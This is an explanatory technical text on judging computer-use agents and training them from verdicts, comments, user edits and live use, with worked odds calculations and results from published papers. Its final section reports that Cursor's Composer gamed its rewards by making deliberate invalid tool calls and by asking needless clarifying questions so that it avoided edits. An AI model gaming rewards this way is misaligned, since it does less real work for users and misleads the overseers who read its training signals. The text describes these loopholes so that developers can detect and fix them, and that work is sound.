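Treating a requirement as unmet only when two separate checks flag it reduces false alarms. If the checks err independently and each wrongly flags a met requirement 5% of the time, both will do so only 0.25% of the time. But if each catches 90% of real violations, both will catch only 81%. That may be acceptable for a formatting rule, but for a possible leak of company records, one flag should be enough to hold the attempt until someone reviews it.

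An average is still useful for ranking the attempts that no veto has ruled out. They can also be ranked by the most important score, with the others used to break ties. When Lu and colleagues' agent has made several versions of a website, it keeps the one that works best, or the best-looking one if several work equally well. The choice of version matters because improving one quality can damage another. Adding functional tests to the agent's feedback raised the share of tests passed from 46.6% to 49.9% but lowered the appearance score from 3.6 to 3.4, probably because some repairs spoiled the layout. Letting the agent return to earlier versions and keep the best one raised these figures to 52.6% and 3.8.

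### Updating the odds

A developer can estimate the probability that an attempt succeeded by starting with the agent's usual success rate and updating it with each signal. Neither an average nor a veto gives this probability. The calculation uses odds, which are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. A success rate of 20% gives odds of 0.2 ÷ 0.8, or 0.25.

new odds = old odds × (share of successes with this signal ÷ share of failures with this signal)

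probability = odds ÷ (1 + odds)

On Rosset and colleagues' 106 web attempts, the Universal Verifier had a false positive rate of 0.08 and a false negative rate of 0.31, so it passed 8% of failed attempts and 69% of successful ones. A successful attempt was therefore about 8.6 times as likely to pass as a failed one (0.69 ÷ 0.08). If half of an agent's attempts succeed, a pass raises the odds of success from 1 to 8.6, a probability of about 90%. If only a fifth succeed, a pass raises the odds from 0.25 to about 2.16, a probability of only 68%.

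The user's actions also change the odds. Suppose users leave 80% of good spreadsheets unedited but only 40% of bad ones. An unedited spreadsheet is then twice as likely after good work, so the odds double to 4.3 and the probability rises from 68% to 81%. Users edit the other 20% of good spreadsheets and 60% of bad ones, so an edit would instead divide the original odds by three.

| Evidence | Chance of success if half of attempts succeed | Chance of success if a fifth succeed |
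|---|---|---|
| None yet | 50% | 20% |
| Judge fails the attempt | 25% | 8% |
| Judge passes it | 90% | 68% |
| Judge passes it, user edits the result | 74% | 42% |
| Judge passes it, user leaves it unedited | 95% | 81% |

The result depends heavily on the starting rate, so a developer should use the rate for the same agent on similar tasks. It also depends on the error rates, and the judge's are uncertain. The judge passed about 7 of 89 failures, so its true false positive rate could plausibly be anywhere from 4% to 15%, and the 68% in the table could be anywhere from 53% to 81%. This uncertainty is at least as large as the gain from knowing that the user made no edits.

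The developer also has to measure how often users edit good and bad work, because the 80% and 40% used here are invented. The developer could have people check a random sample of attempts and then see which ones users edited. Real signals may be weaker than in this example.

### When the judge and the user miss the same thing

Multiplying the odds in this way assumes that the signals' errors are independent. They probably aren't when the judge and the user look at the same screen. A failed attempt that fools the judge is likely to look correct, so the user is also likely to leave it alone.

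Consider 1,000 attempts, of which 200 succeed. The judge passes 138 of the successes and 64 of the failures. Users leave 80% of the good spreadsheets unedited, or about 110. How far the lack of edits should raise confidence depends on what they do with the 64 bad ones:

| Share of the 64 bad spreadsheets left unedited | Number left unedited | Chance that an unedited spreadsheet is good |
|---|---|---|
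| 40%, as for bad work in general | 26 | 81% |
| 60% | 38 | 74% |
| 80%, as for good work | 51 | 68% |

In the last row, the lack of edits adds no information beyond the judge's verdict. The receipts attempt could easily be such a case. If the judge misses the screenshot of the staff channel and the finance manager opens only the spreadsheet, both will approve it for the same reason.

A developer can fix this by measuring the second signal only among attempts that the judge passed. People can check a sample of these and count how often users edited the good and the bad ones. But with a good judge this takes a lot of checking, since only 64 of the 1,000 attempts were failures that the judge passed. Without that data, it is safer to assume that an unedited result adds little evidence.

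Adding a signal from a different source often helps more than repeating the same check. Sun and colleagues ran their judge three times on the same phone attempts, using code and structured data from the phone. Combining the three runs matched the reference verdicts in 80.9% of cases, only slightly more than the best single run's 79.1%. Adding a run that could also look at images raised agreement to 87.0%. Repeating a check reduces random errors but not mistakes that every run makes. For the receipts task, looking up who belongs to each channel would therefore add more than a second reading of the screenshots.

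In a weighted average, a developer can allow for overlap by giving redundant signals less weight. *Do Specialist Agents Help Code Verifiers?* (2025) suggests this rule:

weight ∝ accuracy × (1 − average correlation with the other judges) × cost of the errors it catches

This rule gave a security checker the largest weight, 0.45, although the checker was right only 20.7% of the time on its own. The checker found problems that the others missed, and security faults are expensive. The researchers chose the cost values by judgement, so the rule is a reasonable starting point but not a proven formula.

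### When the signals conflict

Some conflicts disappear when the developer separates what each person was judging. If the finance manager gives the spreadsheet four stars and the office worker deletes the post, the manager is rating the spreadsheet and the worker is correcting where it was posted. Averaging the two signals would hide both the good spreadsheet and the posting mistake.

If two signals concern the same fact, the developer should prefer the one that observes it more directly. In Sun and colleagues' tests, one desktop recording ended with a finished export, and the other judges passed it. But an earlier preview frame showed the text at the top of the image instead of in the centre.

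User actions need interpreting before they go into any formula. Someone who spends more than 30 seconds on a linked page may have found the summary inadequate, or may have become curious about a related topic. Wang, Shi and colleagues therefore have a model label each action, in context, as a sign of satisfaction, dissatisfaction or neither before it estimates the overall rating. In the larger of their two datasets, a fixed rule based on reading time had a correlation of 0.29 with users' ratings, and one based on clicks and repeated searches had a correlation of 0.18. Their method, after training on other users' ratings, reached 0.46.

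The same approach works when a user edits an attempt that the judge passed. The odds that the attempt succeeded should fall sharply if the user corrected a total, but hardly change if the user only reordered the departments.

Recording a missing signal as 0 can make the signals appear to conflict when they don't. The receipts attempt averages 0.94 if the finance manager's missing rating is left out, but 0.63 if the software records it as 0. Hong and colleagues found that explicit ratings are rare, so most attempts will be missing at least one signal.

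*A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a judge trained mostly on work whose outcome was unknown. The team had about 152,000 pieces of work by coding agents, but knew for only 4% of them how much of the agent's code people had kept. They had a model label every piece for up to 24 features, such as whether the agent had skipped testing or the user had asked to undo something. The judge learned to predict these labels as well as whether the code would survive, so it could learn even from work with no known outcome. Judges trained only on benchmark tasks did no better than chance at predicting real outcomes.

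### When to call in a person

A judge can leave some attempts undecided. Sun and colleagues' judge does this when it can't tell whether a hard requirement was met or when separate runs reach opposite verdicts. It decided 82% of phone tasks, 78% of desktop tasks and 70% of tasks in scientific software, and 95.1%, 88.7% and 91.6% of those verdicts, respectively, were correct.

Leaving attempts undecided works better than forcing a verdict. On a set of difficult phone attempts, the combined runs wrongly failed 2 successful attempts, while a majority vote that counted each undecided run as a fail wrongly failed about 20. However, people then have to review the undecided attempts. For every 100 attempts, this would take between 4.5 and 7.5 hours, at 15 minutes per undecided attempt.

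For the rest, a developer can compare the cost of a review with the cost of a mistake. A review is worth doing if:

chance that the verdict is wrong × cost of acting on a wrong verdict > cost of the review

Suppose a review takes 15 minutes and a faulty spreadsheet takes an hour to fix later. If the developer is 81% sure that the attempt succeeded, the expected repair time from accepting it is 0.19 × 60, or about 11 minutes, so a review isn't worthwhile. But if the judge and the user miss the same errors and the true probability is 68%, the expected repair time is about 19 minutes, and a review is worthwhile. This overconfidence leads the developer to skip the reviews that would have exposed it.

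This comparison suits mistakes that someone can undo. A person should look at any suspected disclosure, deletion or payment, even if every other signal is good.

The developer should store the separate signals along with the final verdict. If the weights or vetoes later change, software can recalculate old verdicts without judging the attempts again. The entry for the receipts attempt would list the verdict (failed, because the file reached people who should not have received it), the process score (0.875), the finance manager's rating (four stars) and the edits to the spreadsheet (none).

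## Turning verdicts, comments and edits into training

Developers who store verdicts, comments and edits separately can train on each with a suitable method. They can train the agent to imitate attempts that passed, but to use a comment such as "the departments are in the wrong order", they need a method that can learn from text.

| Feedback | Training method | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Pass or fail for an attempt | Imitate the attempts that passed | Copies the judge's false positives and ignores failures |
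| Preference between two versions | Make the preferred version more likely, relative to the rejected one | Both versions may be poor |
| Pass or fail for several attempts at one task | Reinforcement learning on the final verdict | Treats every step in an attempt alike |
| Score for each step | Reinforcement learning on the steps | The judge may misread what a step does |
| Written comment | Train the agent to act as if it had read the comment | The comment may be wrong, or suit only one user |
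| Edited version | Imitation, preference or reward | Users may correct only part of the work |

### Imitating the attempts that pass

The simplest method, imitating only the attempts that pass, is also the most common one for computer-use agents, according to He, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *PRO-CUA*. Training adjusts the model to increase this sum over every step of those attempts:

sum of log(probability of the recorded thought and action, given the instruction, the earlier steps and the current screen)

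Echo's code completions and the edited website-building records of Li, Ge and colleagues also serve as examples to imitate, but they are corrections rather than attempts that passed.

Suppose an agent makes 1,000 attempts and succeeds on 300. The table shows what two judges would keep, based on the error rates Rosset and colleagues measured on web tasks for WebJudge with o4-mini and for their own Universal Verifier.

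| Judge | False positive rate | False negative rate | Good attempts kept | Bad attempts kept | Share of training set that is bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebJudge | 0.40 | 0.12 | 264 | 280 | 51% |
| Universal Verifier | 0.08 | 0.31 | 207 | 56 | 21% |

WebJudge keeps 57 more good attempts than the Universal Verifier, but also 224 more bad ones. A developer using the Universal Verifier could get another 57 good attempts by running the agent about 275 more times, which would add about 15 bad ones.

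The proportion of good attempts among those kept also depends on how often the agent succeeds. If only 50 of the 1,000 attempts had succeeded, even the Universal Verifier would keep about 35 good attempts and 76 bad ones. It therefore makes sense to start with tasks the agent already completes fairly often.

Imitation also favours easy tasks and never shows the model what to avoid, as He and colleagues point out. If an agent makes ten attempts at each of two tasks, and succeeds nine times on one and once on the other, nine of the ten successful attempts it learns from will show it something it can already do. A developer can limit the number of examples per task, but it is harder to remove the bad steps inside successful attempts, which the agent will learn to copy along with the good ones.

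### Learning from preferred and rejected versions

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) uses pairs, so the model also learns from the worse version. Each pair consists of a task x, a preferred version y⁺ and a rejected version y⁻. The developer keeps an unchanged copy of the model as a reference, and trains the model to maximise:

average of log σ(β × [log(π(y⁺|x) ÷ π_ref(y⁺|x)) − log(π(y⁻|x) ÷ π_ref(y⁻|x))])

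Here π is the probability the model in training gives to a version, and π_ref is the probability the reference gives it. The function σ(z) = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β sets how much a given departure from the reference counts. The formula measures whether training has raised the probability of the preferred version more than that of the rejected one.

Before training, the two models are identical, so both logarithms are 0 and σ gives 0.5. If β is 1 and training doubles the probability of the preferred version and halves that of the rejected one, the logarithms become 0.69 and −0.69. Their difference is 1.39 and σ gives 0.8, so the model now implies an 80% chance that a user would prefer y⁺. This calculation uses the same Bradley–Terry formula that *Computer Agent Arena* uses to rank agents, with the two logarithms as the strengths.

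Because only the difference counts, the result is also 0.8 if training halves the probability of the preferred version and cuts the probability of the rejected one to an eighth of what it was. This can cause trouble, because the model then produces both versions less often, and outputs that nobody has compared take their place.

If a judge reverses a pair by ranking the worse result higher, that pair trains the model in the wrong direction. Early in training, a reversed pair roughly cancels a similar correct one, so 100 pairs with 20 reversed have about the same effect as 60 correct pairs.

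Luo, Cobbley and colleagues (2025), in *DPO Learning with LLMs-Judge Signal for Computer Use Agents*, used GPT-4o's scores to train UI-TARS-2B, an agent small enough to run on a user's machine. The agent proposed ten next steps for each screen, and GPT-4o, which was shown the correct step, scored each proposal from 0 to 100. The researchers paired the correct step with proposals that scored below 80, and paired higher-scoring proposals with lower-scoring ones.

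After training on both kinds of pair, the agent completed 9.3% of OSWorld tasks within 15 steps, up from 6.9%. With a limit of 50 steps, it completed 8.2%, compared with the original agent's 8.8%. Luo and colleagues suspect that errors built up over longer attempts, though hardware failures also disrupted some of the 50-step runs. Pairs of single steps probably gave the agent little practice in recovering from its own mistakes.

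### Reinforcement learning on the final verdict

Reinforcement learning uses whole attempts, including the failures. In a common method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the judge gives each attempt at a task a reward of 1 or 0, and the software compares it with the others in the group:

advantage = (reward − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation

Training raises the probability of actions in attempts with positive advantages and lowers it for actions in attempts with negative advantages. Two limits keep the model from changing too fast. Moving an action's probability by more than a set proportion, such as 20%, brings no further gain in the training objective, and a penalty grows as the model moves away from a reference copy.

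Suppose the agent tries the receipts task four times. Attempt A succeeds, B posts the file to the whole staff, and C and D get the totals wrong. The table compares the correct verdicts with those of a judge that mistakenly passes B.

| Attempt | Correct reward | Advantage | Reward if the judge passes B | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: succeeds | 1 | +1.73 | 1 | +1 |
| B: posts to all staff | 0 | −0.58 | 1 | +1 |
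| C: wrong totals | 0 | −0.58 | 0 | −1 |
| D: wrong totals | 0 | −0.58 | 0 | −1 |

With the mistaken pass, training encourages B as much as A, and encourages A less than it should. If the judge instead fails A by mistake, all four rewards are 0 and the agent learns nothing from the group. If two attempts succeed and the judge rejects one, the rejected attempt gets an advantage of −0.58, so training makes a successful attempt less likely.

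Sumyk and Kosovan (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation*, trained the agent UI-TARS on the verdicts of a judge that saw only the instruction and the final screenshot. They used Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), in which a second model's prediction of the reward replaces the group mean. They set aside a third of their 7,560 tasks to measure the judge's error rates on each operating system, then corrected each reward with the formula for correcting a measured success rate, using the verdict (1 or 0) in place of the measured rate.

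With WebJudge's rates of 0.40 and 0.12, a pass verdict would be worth 1.25 and a fail verdict −0.83. Over many attempts, successful ones would average 1 and failed ones 0, as they would with a perfect judge.

The table shows the share of tasks completed on three benchmarks.

| Training | macOSWorld | Windows Agent Arena | OSWorld (Linux) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.4% | 33.1% | 28.3% |
| Uncorrected rewards, one agent for all systems | 12.9% | 38.3% | 38.5% |
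| Corrected rewards, one agent for all systems | 14.4% | 40.3% | 39.9% |
| Uncorrected rewards, one agent per system | 14.9% | 35.7% | 41.8% |
| Corrected rewards, one agent per system | 20.3% | 44.2% | 43.2% |

Even uncorrected verdicts from a single screenshot improved the agent everywhere. With one agent per system, correcting the verdicts added another 5.1 percentage points on average.

It is unclear why the correction helps. For an agent trained on one system, the correction multiplies every verdict by the same number and subtracts the same amount, so the same attempts still get the higher rewards. In GRPO, subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation would cancel the correction completely. Sumyk and Kosovan acknowledge that this kind of rescaling makes no difference in expectation, although it can affect how stable training is in practice. Some of the gain may therefore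 come from larger updates or from chance.

The correction also assumes that the judge's errors are random. If the judge passes every attempt that ends with a tidy spreadsheet on the screen, an attempt that ends that way will get a reward of 1.25 every time, even if the agent posted the file to the whole staff. The error rates can change during training, as the agent reaches screens it rarely reached before.

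A developer can watch for this with a check that does not affect the reward. In *WebHarbor* (2026), the reward comes from a judge that reads the final answer, the actions and three recent screenshots. A script for each task also runs, but its result is only logged, so the agent never trains on it.

### Rewarding each step

A final verdict gives every step in an attempt the same advantage. When the receipts attempt fails, training makes the correct sums less likely along with the post to the whole staff. He and colleagues avoid this by judging steps separately:

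1. **Collect situations.** The agent attempts 256 tasks of up to 20 steps each, and the system saves the screen and the history before every step. It keeps only attempts in which the agent finished and gave an answer, whether right or wrong.
2. **Propose actions.** For each saved situation, the agent proposes several possible next actions, but does not carry them out.
3. **Judge them.** A model receives the instruction, the history and the screenshot, with a mark where the proposed action would click. It gives 1 if the action would help complete the task and 0 if it wouldn't.
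4. **Compare them.** GRPO makes the helpful actions more likely than the unhelpful ones proposed for the same situation.

The researchers repeated this cycle ten times. They compared it with imitation and with a rule that rewarded a proposal only if it matched the action in a successful attempt. These are the shares of web tasks that two sizes of Qwen3-VL completed after each kind of training:

| Model and training | WebVoyager | Mind2Web-Live | Online-Mind2Web |
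|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, none | 27.5% | 18.1% | 16.7% |
| 4B, imitation | 29.7% | 26.4% | 23.7% |
| 4B, matching rule | 34.7% | 27.8% | 29.9% |
| 4B, step judge | 42.4% | 34.7% | 28.8% |
| 8B, none | 25.6% | 20.8% | 12.2% |
| 8B, imitation | 31.8% | 23.6% | 26.9% |
| 8B, matching rule | 33.8% | 25.0% | 26.2% |
| 8B, step judge | 43.2% | 30.6% | 28.2% |

The step judge did best in five of the six comparisons. It could use failed attempts, which the other two methods discard, and reward good actions that differed from the recorded ones. Its lead was largest on WebVoyager, which the training tasks imitated.

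GPT-5 judged whether each test attempt succeeded, using the WebVoyager method. When Rosset and colleagues ran that method with GPT-5.2, it passed 28% of failed attempts, so the true success rates may be well below those in the table. The ranking of the training methods is more reliable, if GPT-5 wrongly passed failed attempts at about the same rate for every agent.

In a separate test, He and colleagues trained only on steps from successful attempts and compared two step judges. Qwen3-VL-4B gave an average reward above 0.7, while GPT-5 mini gave about 0.5. The resulting agents completed 36.6% and 36.8% of WebVoyager tasks, compared with 34.7% for the matching rule. GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward, so a lenient judge does little harm as long as it still separates better actions from worse ones.

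This doesn't protect against a judge that consistently misses one kind of mistake. Because the proposed actions never run, the judge has to guess what each would do. A click on a channel named "Finance" looks helpful even if the whole staff reads that channel.

*CLIFT* (2026) scores steps that the agent has carried out, comparing each with others at the same point in the task and on the same web page. It also adds a bonus when a separate check finds supporting evidence. The bonus never lowers a step's reward, so it can help when the judge scores a good step too harshly, but it can't remove credit given to a bad step.

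### Adding written guidance to the scores

A score of 0 shows that a step was bad but not what the agent should have done. *ComputerSD* (Du, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trains the agent on written advice as well as scores. The method shows the agent advice about a step the agent has already taken, measures how the advice changes its choices, and trains it to make those choices without the advice.

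After each action, a second model called the analyser compares the screens before and after. It scores the action and writes what the agent should do and avoid in that situation. One task was to make an office program save automatically every three minutes, and the agent began by opening the Tools menu. The analyser's advice was to choose Options, set the interval there, and leave unrelated menu items alone.

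The system then adds this advice to the agent's prompt and recalculates the probability of each word the agent had written:

shift = log(probability with the advice) − log(probability without it)

A positive shift suggests that training should make the word more likely. But the shifts are unreliable on their own, since advice lowered the probability of more than 80% of the words in correct steps. Du and colleagues therefore give each shift a weight that depends on whether it agrees with the score:

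weight = σ(5 × score × shift)

If the score is 1, a shift of 0.5 gets a weight of 0.92, while a shift of −0.5 gets 0.08. Training combines these weighted shifts with ordinary GRPO on the final result. The analyser is needed only during training.

The table compares this with GRPO alone on OSWorld-Verified, a corrected version of OSWorld. The agents never trained on Chrome tasks or tasks that involved several applications.

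| Agent and tasks | Before training | GRPO alone | ComputerSD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B, all tasks | 33.8% | 37.9% | 39.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, kinds left out of training | 23.0% | 21.6% | 27.5% |
| EvoCUA-8B, all tasks | 41.3% | 43.8% | 47.9% |
| EvoCUA-8B, kinds left out of training | 31.6% | 30.2% | 35.4% |

The 139 tasks of kinds left out of training are the fairer test, because the agents had practised on the other tasks. On these 139, GRPO alone made both agents slightly worse, while ComputerSD improved them. Each agent completed seven or eight more tasks with ComputerSD than with GRPO alone.

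When the researchers wrote the advice before each attempt instead of after each action, Qwen's overall score fell to 35.0%, below GRPO alone, because the agent often took a different route from the one the advice assumed. Removing the weights lowered the score to 36.6%. With an analyser that had no special training, the score was 38.0%, almost the same as with no advice.

Writing advice for every step slowed training from about 370 attempts per hour to 210. But ComputerSD reached GRPO's final score with 56% as many attempts for Qwen and 22% as many for EvoCUA. At those speeds, training would take about as long as with GRPO for Qwen and about 40% as long for EvoCUA. OSWorld's scripts supplied the final rewards, so the experiment doesn't show how well the method works when a judge is wrong about the result.

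Comments from real users need sorting first, because one message can mix corrections, preferences and new requests. Suppose the finance manager writes, "The sales total is wrong, I'd like the departments in the accounting system's order, and can you do April too?" Li, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Different Feedback, Different Updates*, have a model split such a message and ask of each part whether every correct response to the original task would have to satisfy it:

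- **Yes:** The correct sales total is a requirement. Training makes the model behave by default as it would with that part of the comment in view.
- **Only some would:** The order of the departments is optional. A separate add-on to the model learns to decide when such a refinement suits the task and is still missing.
- **It concerns something else:** The request for April's receipts plays no part in training.

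This sorting limits the damage from treating one person's taste as a general rule. But if the model mistakes a preference for a requirement, the agent's behaviour will change for everyone.

### Training the judge and the agent together

In all these methods, the judge stays the same while the agent changes, which leaves room for reward hacking.

*Double-Helix Co-Training for Computer-Use Generator and Verifier Models* updates the judge and the agent in turn. The judge learns to prefer the action in a trusted demonstration to one that the current agent proposes in the same situation. The agent then trains on the updated judge's scores. As the agent improves, its proposals become more convincing, which gives the judge harder comparisons to learn from. Limits on the size of each update help keep training stable.

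The method uses the lowest step score, or a smoothed version of it, as the reward for the whole attempt. If 120 steps of the receipts attempt score 0.9 and the staff-wide post scores 0.1, the average is 0.89 but the minimum is 0.1, so the one harmful step determines the reward.

False alarms accumulate over the steps of an attempt, as they do with vetoes. If the judge wrongly gives 2% of good steps a low score, and these errors are independent, only 36% of perfect 50-step attempts will receive no low scores.

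The judge had state-of-the-art precision on *AgentRewardBench*. The 7-billion-parameter agent trained with it was competitive on three benchmarks, two of which test whether a model can find the right item on a screen. Neither result shows whether the judge and agent together can finish long office tasks. Learning from demonstrations could also teach the judge to reject actions that differ from the demonstrator's but are equally good.

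### Three ways to learn from an edit

When a user edits an agent's work, the developer gets the original, the edited version and the size of the change. Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026), in *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, compare three ways to use them:

- **Supervised:** The model imitates the edited version.
- **Preference:** The model learns from a pair in which the edited version is preferred and the original rejected, for example with DPO.
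- **Reward:** A second model learns to predict how much users will change a piece of work, and the agent trains to keep that amount low.

Suppose the finance manager corrects the currency symbols in a spreadsheet but leaves the departments in the wrong order. Supervised training teaches the agent both the new symbols and the wrong order. Preference training concentrates on what changed, so it favours the new symbols but provides little signal about the order. Reward training uses only the fact that the edit was small, which suggests that the spreadsheet was nearly right.

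Misra and colleagues' mathematical analysis explains why none of the three methods is always best. Supervised training works well when one round of editing brings the work close to the ideal. Preference training can handle partial edits, but it needs pairs varied enough to distinguish good models from bad ones. Reward training suits cases where the amount of editing follows a simple pattern and the original model already produces good work fairly often.

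They tested the supervised and preference methods on summaries and emails, with a language model playing either a thorough user, who corrected everything that broke its preferences, or a partial user, who corrected only some of it. Each agent learned from one kind of user and was then tested with the thorough one. The table shows how many words the thorough user changed for each word the agent had written, so lower is better.

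| Training | Summaries, thorough edits | Summaries, partial edits | Emails, thorough edits | Emails, partial edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Supervised | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| Preference (DPO) | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Both objectives at once | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| Choosing among the three trained models | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.37 |

Supervised training on thorough edits halved the amount of editing that summaries needed, but training on partial edits barely helped. With partial edits, DPO did better than supervised training, but with thorough edits it made the summaries worse than no training did. Models trained with DPO tended to repeat themselves until they reached the length limit, though the researchers cut off long repetitions before scoring.

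Combining the two objectives worked best for summaries but poorly for emails with partial edits. The last row of the table shows a safer option. The developer trains three models, one with each objective and one with both, and chooses among them as users edit their work. For each new task, the system picks the model with the lowest value of:

average editing so far − α × √(log(number of tasks so far) ÷ number of times used)

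The second term favours models that the system has rarely tried, and α sets how strongly. This approach never won outright, because it gives some tasks to worse models, but it never failed badly.

The three methods also treat unedited work differently. Supervised training imitates it as if it were correct. Preference training gets no signal from it, because the two versions in the pair are identical and the two halves of the DPO formula cancel. Reward training gives it the best possible score, even if the user missed a mistake. The size of an edit is also a poor guide to its importance. Correcting a total from 4,210 to 4,120 changes only two digits, while reordering the departments changes most of the sheet but may matter less.

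### When an expert should correct the judge

Expert judgement costs too much to supply every reward, so a developer needs to decide when to use it. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) train an agent against a cheap judge until the agent starts to exploit the judge's weaknesses. They then collect an expert's comments on the agent's latest work, use them to improve the judge, and resume training.

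In their experiments, a stronger Claude model served as the expert. Qwen3-8B learned to write short stories, and Claude Haiku 4.5 learned to plan AI safety experiments. Each model also acted as the cheap judge for its own task. Training directly on the expert's scores took about 100,000 judgements, and the researchers counted the resulting improvement as 100%.

| Source of rewards | Stories | Experiment plans |
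|---|---|---|
| Cheap judge, unchanged | 8% | 39% |
| Cheap judge with rubrics based on the expert's comments | 35%, with about 50 times fewer expert judgements | 35%, with about 30 times fewer |
| Cheap judge trained on the expert's comments | 80% with up to 20 times fewer, or 100% with 3 times fewer | 100%, with 10 times fewer |

Improving the judge's instructions soon stopped helping, and for experiment plans it worked no better than leaving the judge unchanged. Training the judge worked much better, but the expert's comments were essential. With a judge trained only on the expert's scores, the agent's work began to get worse after fewer than 200 training steps. A judge trained only on the comments did as well as one trained on both. These results come from one or two runs of each method, and a real expert may be less consistent than the model that played the expert here.

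The timing matters because the damage was hard to reverse. With the untrained judges, Ye and Benton had the expert check about 100 pieces of work after every 50 training steps, and they stopped when the expert's scores clearly fell. The judge's scores can't be used to detect this decline, since they may keep rising while the work gets worse. The trained judges remained more reliable, so updating them at fixed intervals was enough.

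The researchers tried showing the expert the work on which the cheap judge's scores varied most, or on which it disagreed most with the expert. Neither method improved the judge more than picking work at random.

Uncertainty may still help decide which individual rewards need a better judge. *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* proposes using a fast, lightweight reward model for most comparisons and sending only the doubtful ones to a slower, stronger judge. This won't catch mistakes the reward model makes confidently, so the expert should also check a random sample of the work that wasn't sent to the stronger judge.

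Training a judge takes a lot of expert time. Even the method that used the least feedback started with 3,000 expert comments. If each comment took 15 minutes, as long as *AgentHorizon*'s reviewers spent on a recording, writing them would take one person 750 hours. For long computer tasks, a strong model with access to the files will probably have to write most of the comments, with people checking a sample.

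## Training on live use and catching reward hacking

Experts' time is scarce, but a popular product gets reactions from its users all day. Cursor, a program for writing code with AI, uses these reactions to train its coding agent, Composer. (SpaceX completed its purchase of the company in August 2026, as Cursor (2026) announced, and the program's name is now Grok Build, according to Bonifacic (2026), in *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified*.)

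Developers usually train coding agents in simulated projects. The computer is fairly easy to simulate, but the person who gives the instructions and reacts to the results is much harder. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes a way to train on real users instead.

### Cursor's five-hour loop

Each cycle has five steps:

1. **Serve the model.** People work with the current version of Composer, and Cursor records how they respond. One cycle collects billions of tokens, the fragments of words that models read and write.
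2. **Turn responses into rewards.** Software converts what users did and wrote into numbers. Part of the reward depends on the edits Composer made.
3. **Update the model.** Reinforcement learning on these rewards produces a new version.
4. **Test for regressions.** The new version attempts several sets of tasks. One of them is CursorBench, which Cursor builds mostly from its own engineers' requests to agents, according to Jain, in *How we compare model quality in Cursor*.
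5. **Deploy.** If nothing has become significantly worse, users get the new version and the cycle starts again.

The whole process takes about five hours. Jackson and colleagues don't give the full reward formula, but *Continually improving our agent harness*, by Heule and Katz, describes two measures Cursor uses to compare versions of the software around the model. The first is the share of the agent's changes that remain in the user's code after fixed periods. For the second, a language model reads the user's next message. If the user moves on to the next feature, the work was probably good, but if they paste in an error report, it probably wasn't.

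Cursor checked the results with an A/B test, which compares versions by giving them to different groups of users. With live training, Composer 1.5's edits persisted 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups. Responses were also 10.3% faster, which may itself have made users less dissatisfied. Jackson and colleagues don't report the number of users or the margins of error.

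The two main measures also look very similar to the signals Composer was trained on. Their results suggest that training changed those signals as intended, but they are weaker evidence that the code got better. As with Echo's acceptance rate, the share of edits that persist could also rise because the agent attempts less.

Other developers are trying similar methods. For example, *Learning from Online User Feedback for Shopping Agents* (2026) proposes training shopping agents on what customers do and what they tell the agent to change.

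### Why fresh data and large batches matter

Cursor first used live training for Tab, a model that suggests a developer's next edit. The developer presses the Tab key to accept it. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, illustrate the method with a reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, the average reward for making a suggestion is:

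0.75 × p − 0.25 × (1 − p) = p − 0.25

This is positive only when p is above 25%, so the model learns not to make suggestions that are less likely than that to succeed. Cursor's actual reward also depends on the suggestion's size.

Training then adjusts the model in this direction:

average of reward × gradient of log(probability of the action taken)

The gradient is the change to the model that would most increase the probability of a given action. The formula works only if the average is taken over actions chosen by the model being trained. After an update, the old records come from an earlier version of the model.

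Suppose an old version of Cursor's Tab model often suggested deleting comments, and developers usually refused. After a few updates, the model rarely suggests this. More training on the old refusals would make it suggest deletions even less often, including ones that developers would now accept. The old records also contain no reactions to the suggestions it makes instead. Cursor therefore releases each new version and collects reactions to it before the next update. Each round of release and collection takes 1.5 to 2 hours.

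Large batches matter because individual reactions are noisy. A developer may reject a good suggestion because they were already typing the same thing. The noise in the average falls with the square root of the number of reactions, so halving it takes four times as many. Tab handles more than 400 million requests a day, which makes such batches practical.

The new Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and developers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If the old model made 1,000 suggestions and developers accepted 300, the new one would make 790 and developers would accept about 303. They would get almost the same amount of help, with about 487 unwanted suggestions instead of 700.

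### Two loopholes in Composer's rewards

Composer learned ways to avoid negative rewards without doing better work. The first involved tool calls, the commands an agent uses to read a file or run a program. Cursor originally discarded any example that contained an invalid call, so those examples never brought a negative reward. Composer learned to make an invalid call when it was likely to fail the task.

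A simplified reward shows why this worked. Suppose the agent gets 1 for success and −1 for failure. On a task with a 20% chance of success, an honest attempt averages −0.6, so training makes honest attempts at such tasks less likely. Broken calls receive no penalty, so they become relatively more likely. Cursor fixed this by keeping the broken calls as negative examples. If a broken call always gets −1, an honest attempt never scores lower.

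The second loophole was harder to see because a good agent should ask for clarification when an instruction is ambiguous. Composer learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, since it got no penalty for code it didn't write. The reward never made asking less attractive than editing, so the share of responses containing edits began to fall sharply. Cursor's staff noticed this through monitoring and changed the reward until the rate stabilised.

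Jackson and colleagues don't describe the new formula. In the simplified example, an agent that scores 0 for asking a question will ask whenever its chance of success is below 50%. Subtracting 0.2 for each question would lower that threshold to 40% but also discourage useful questions. A developer could instead reward the whole exchange, including the work the agent does after the user answers.

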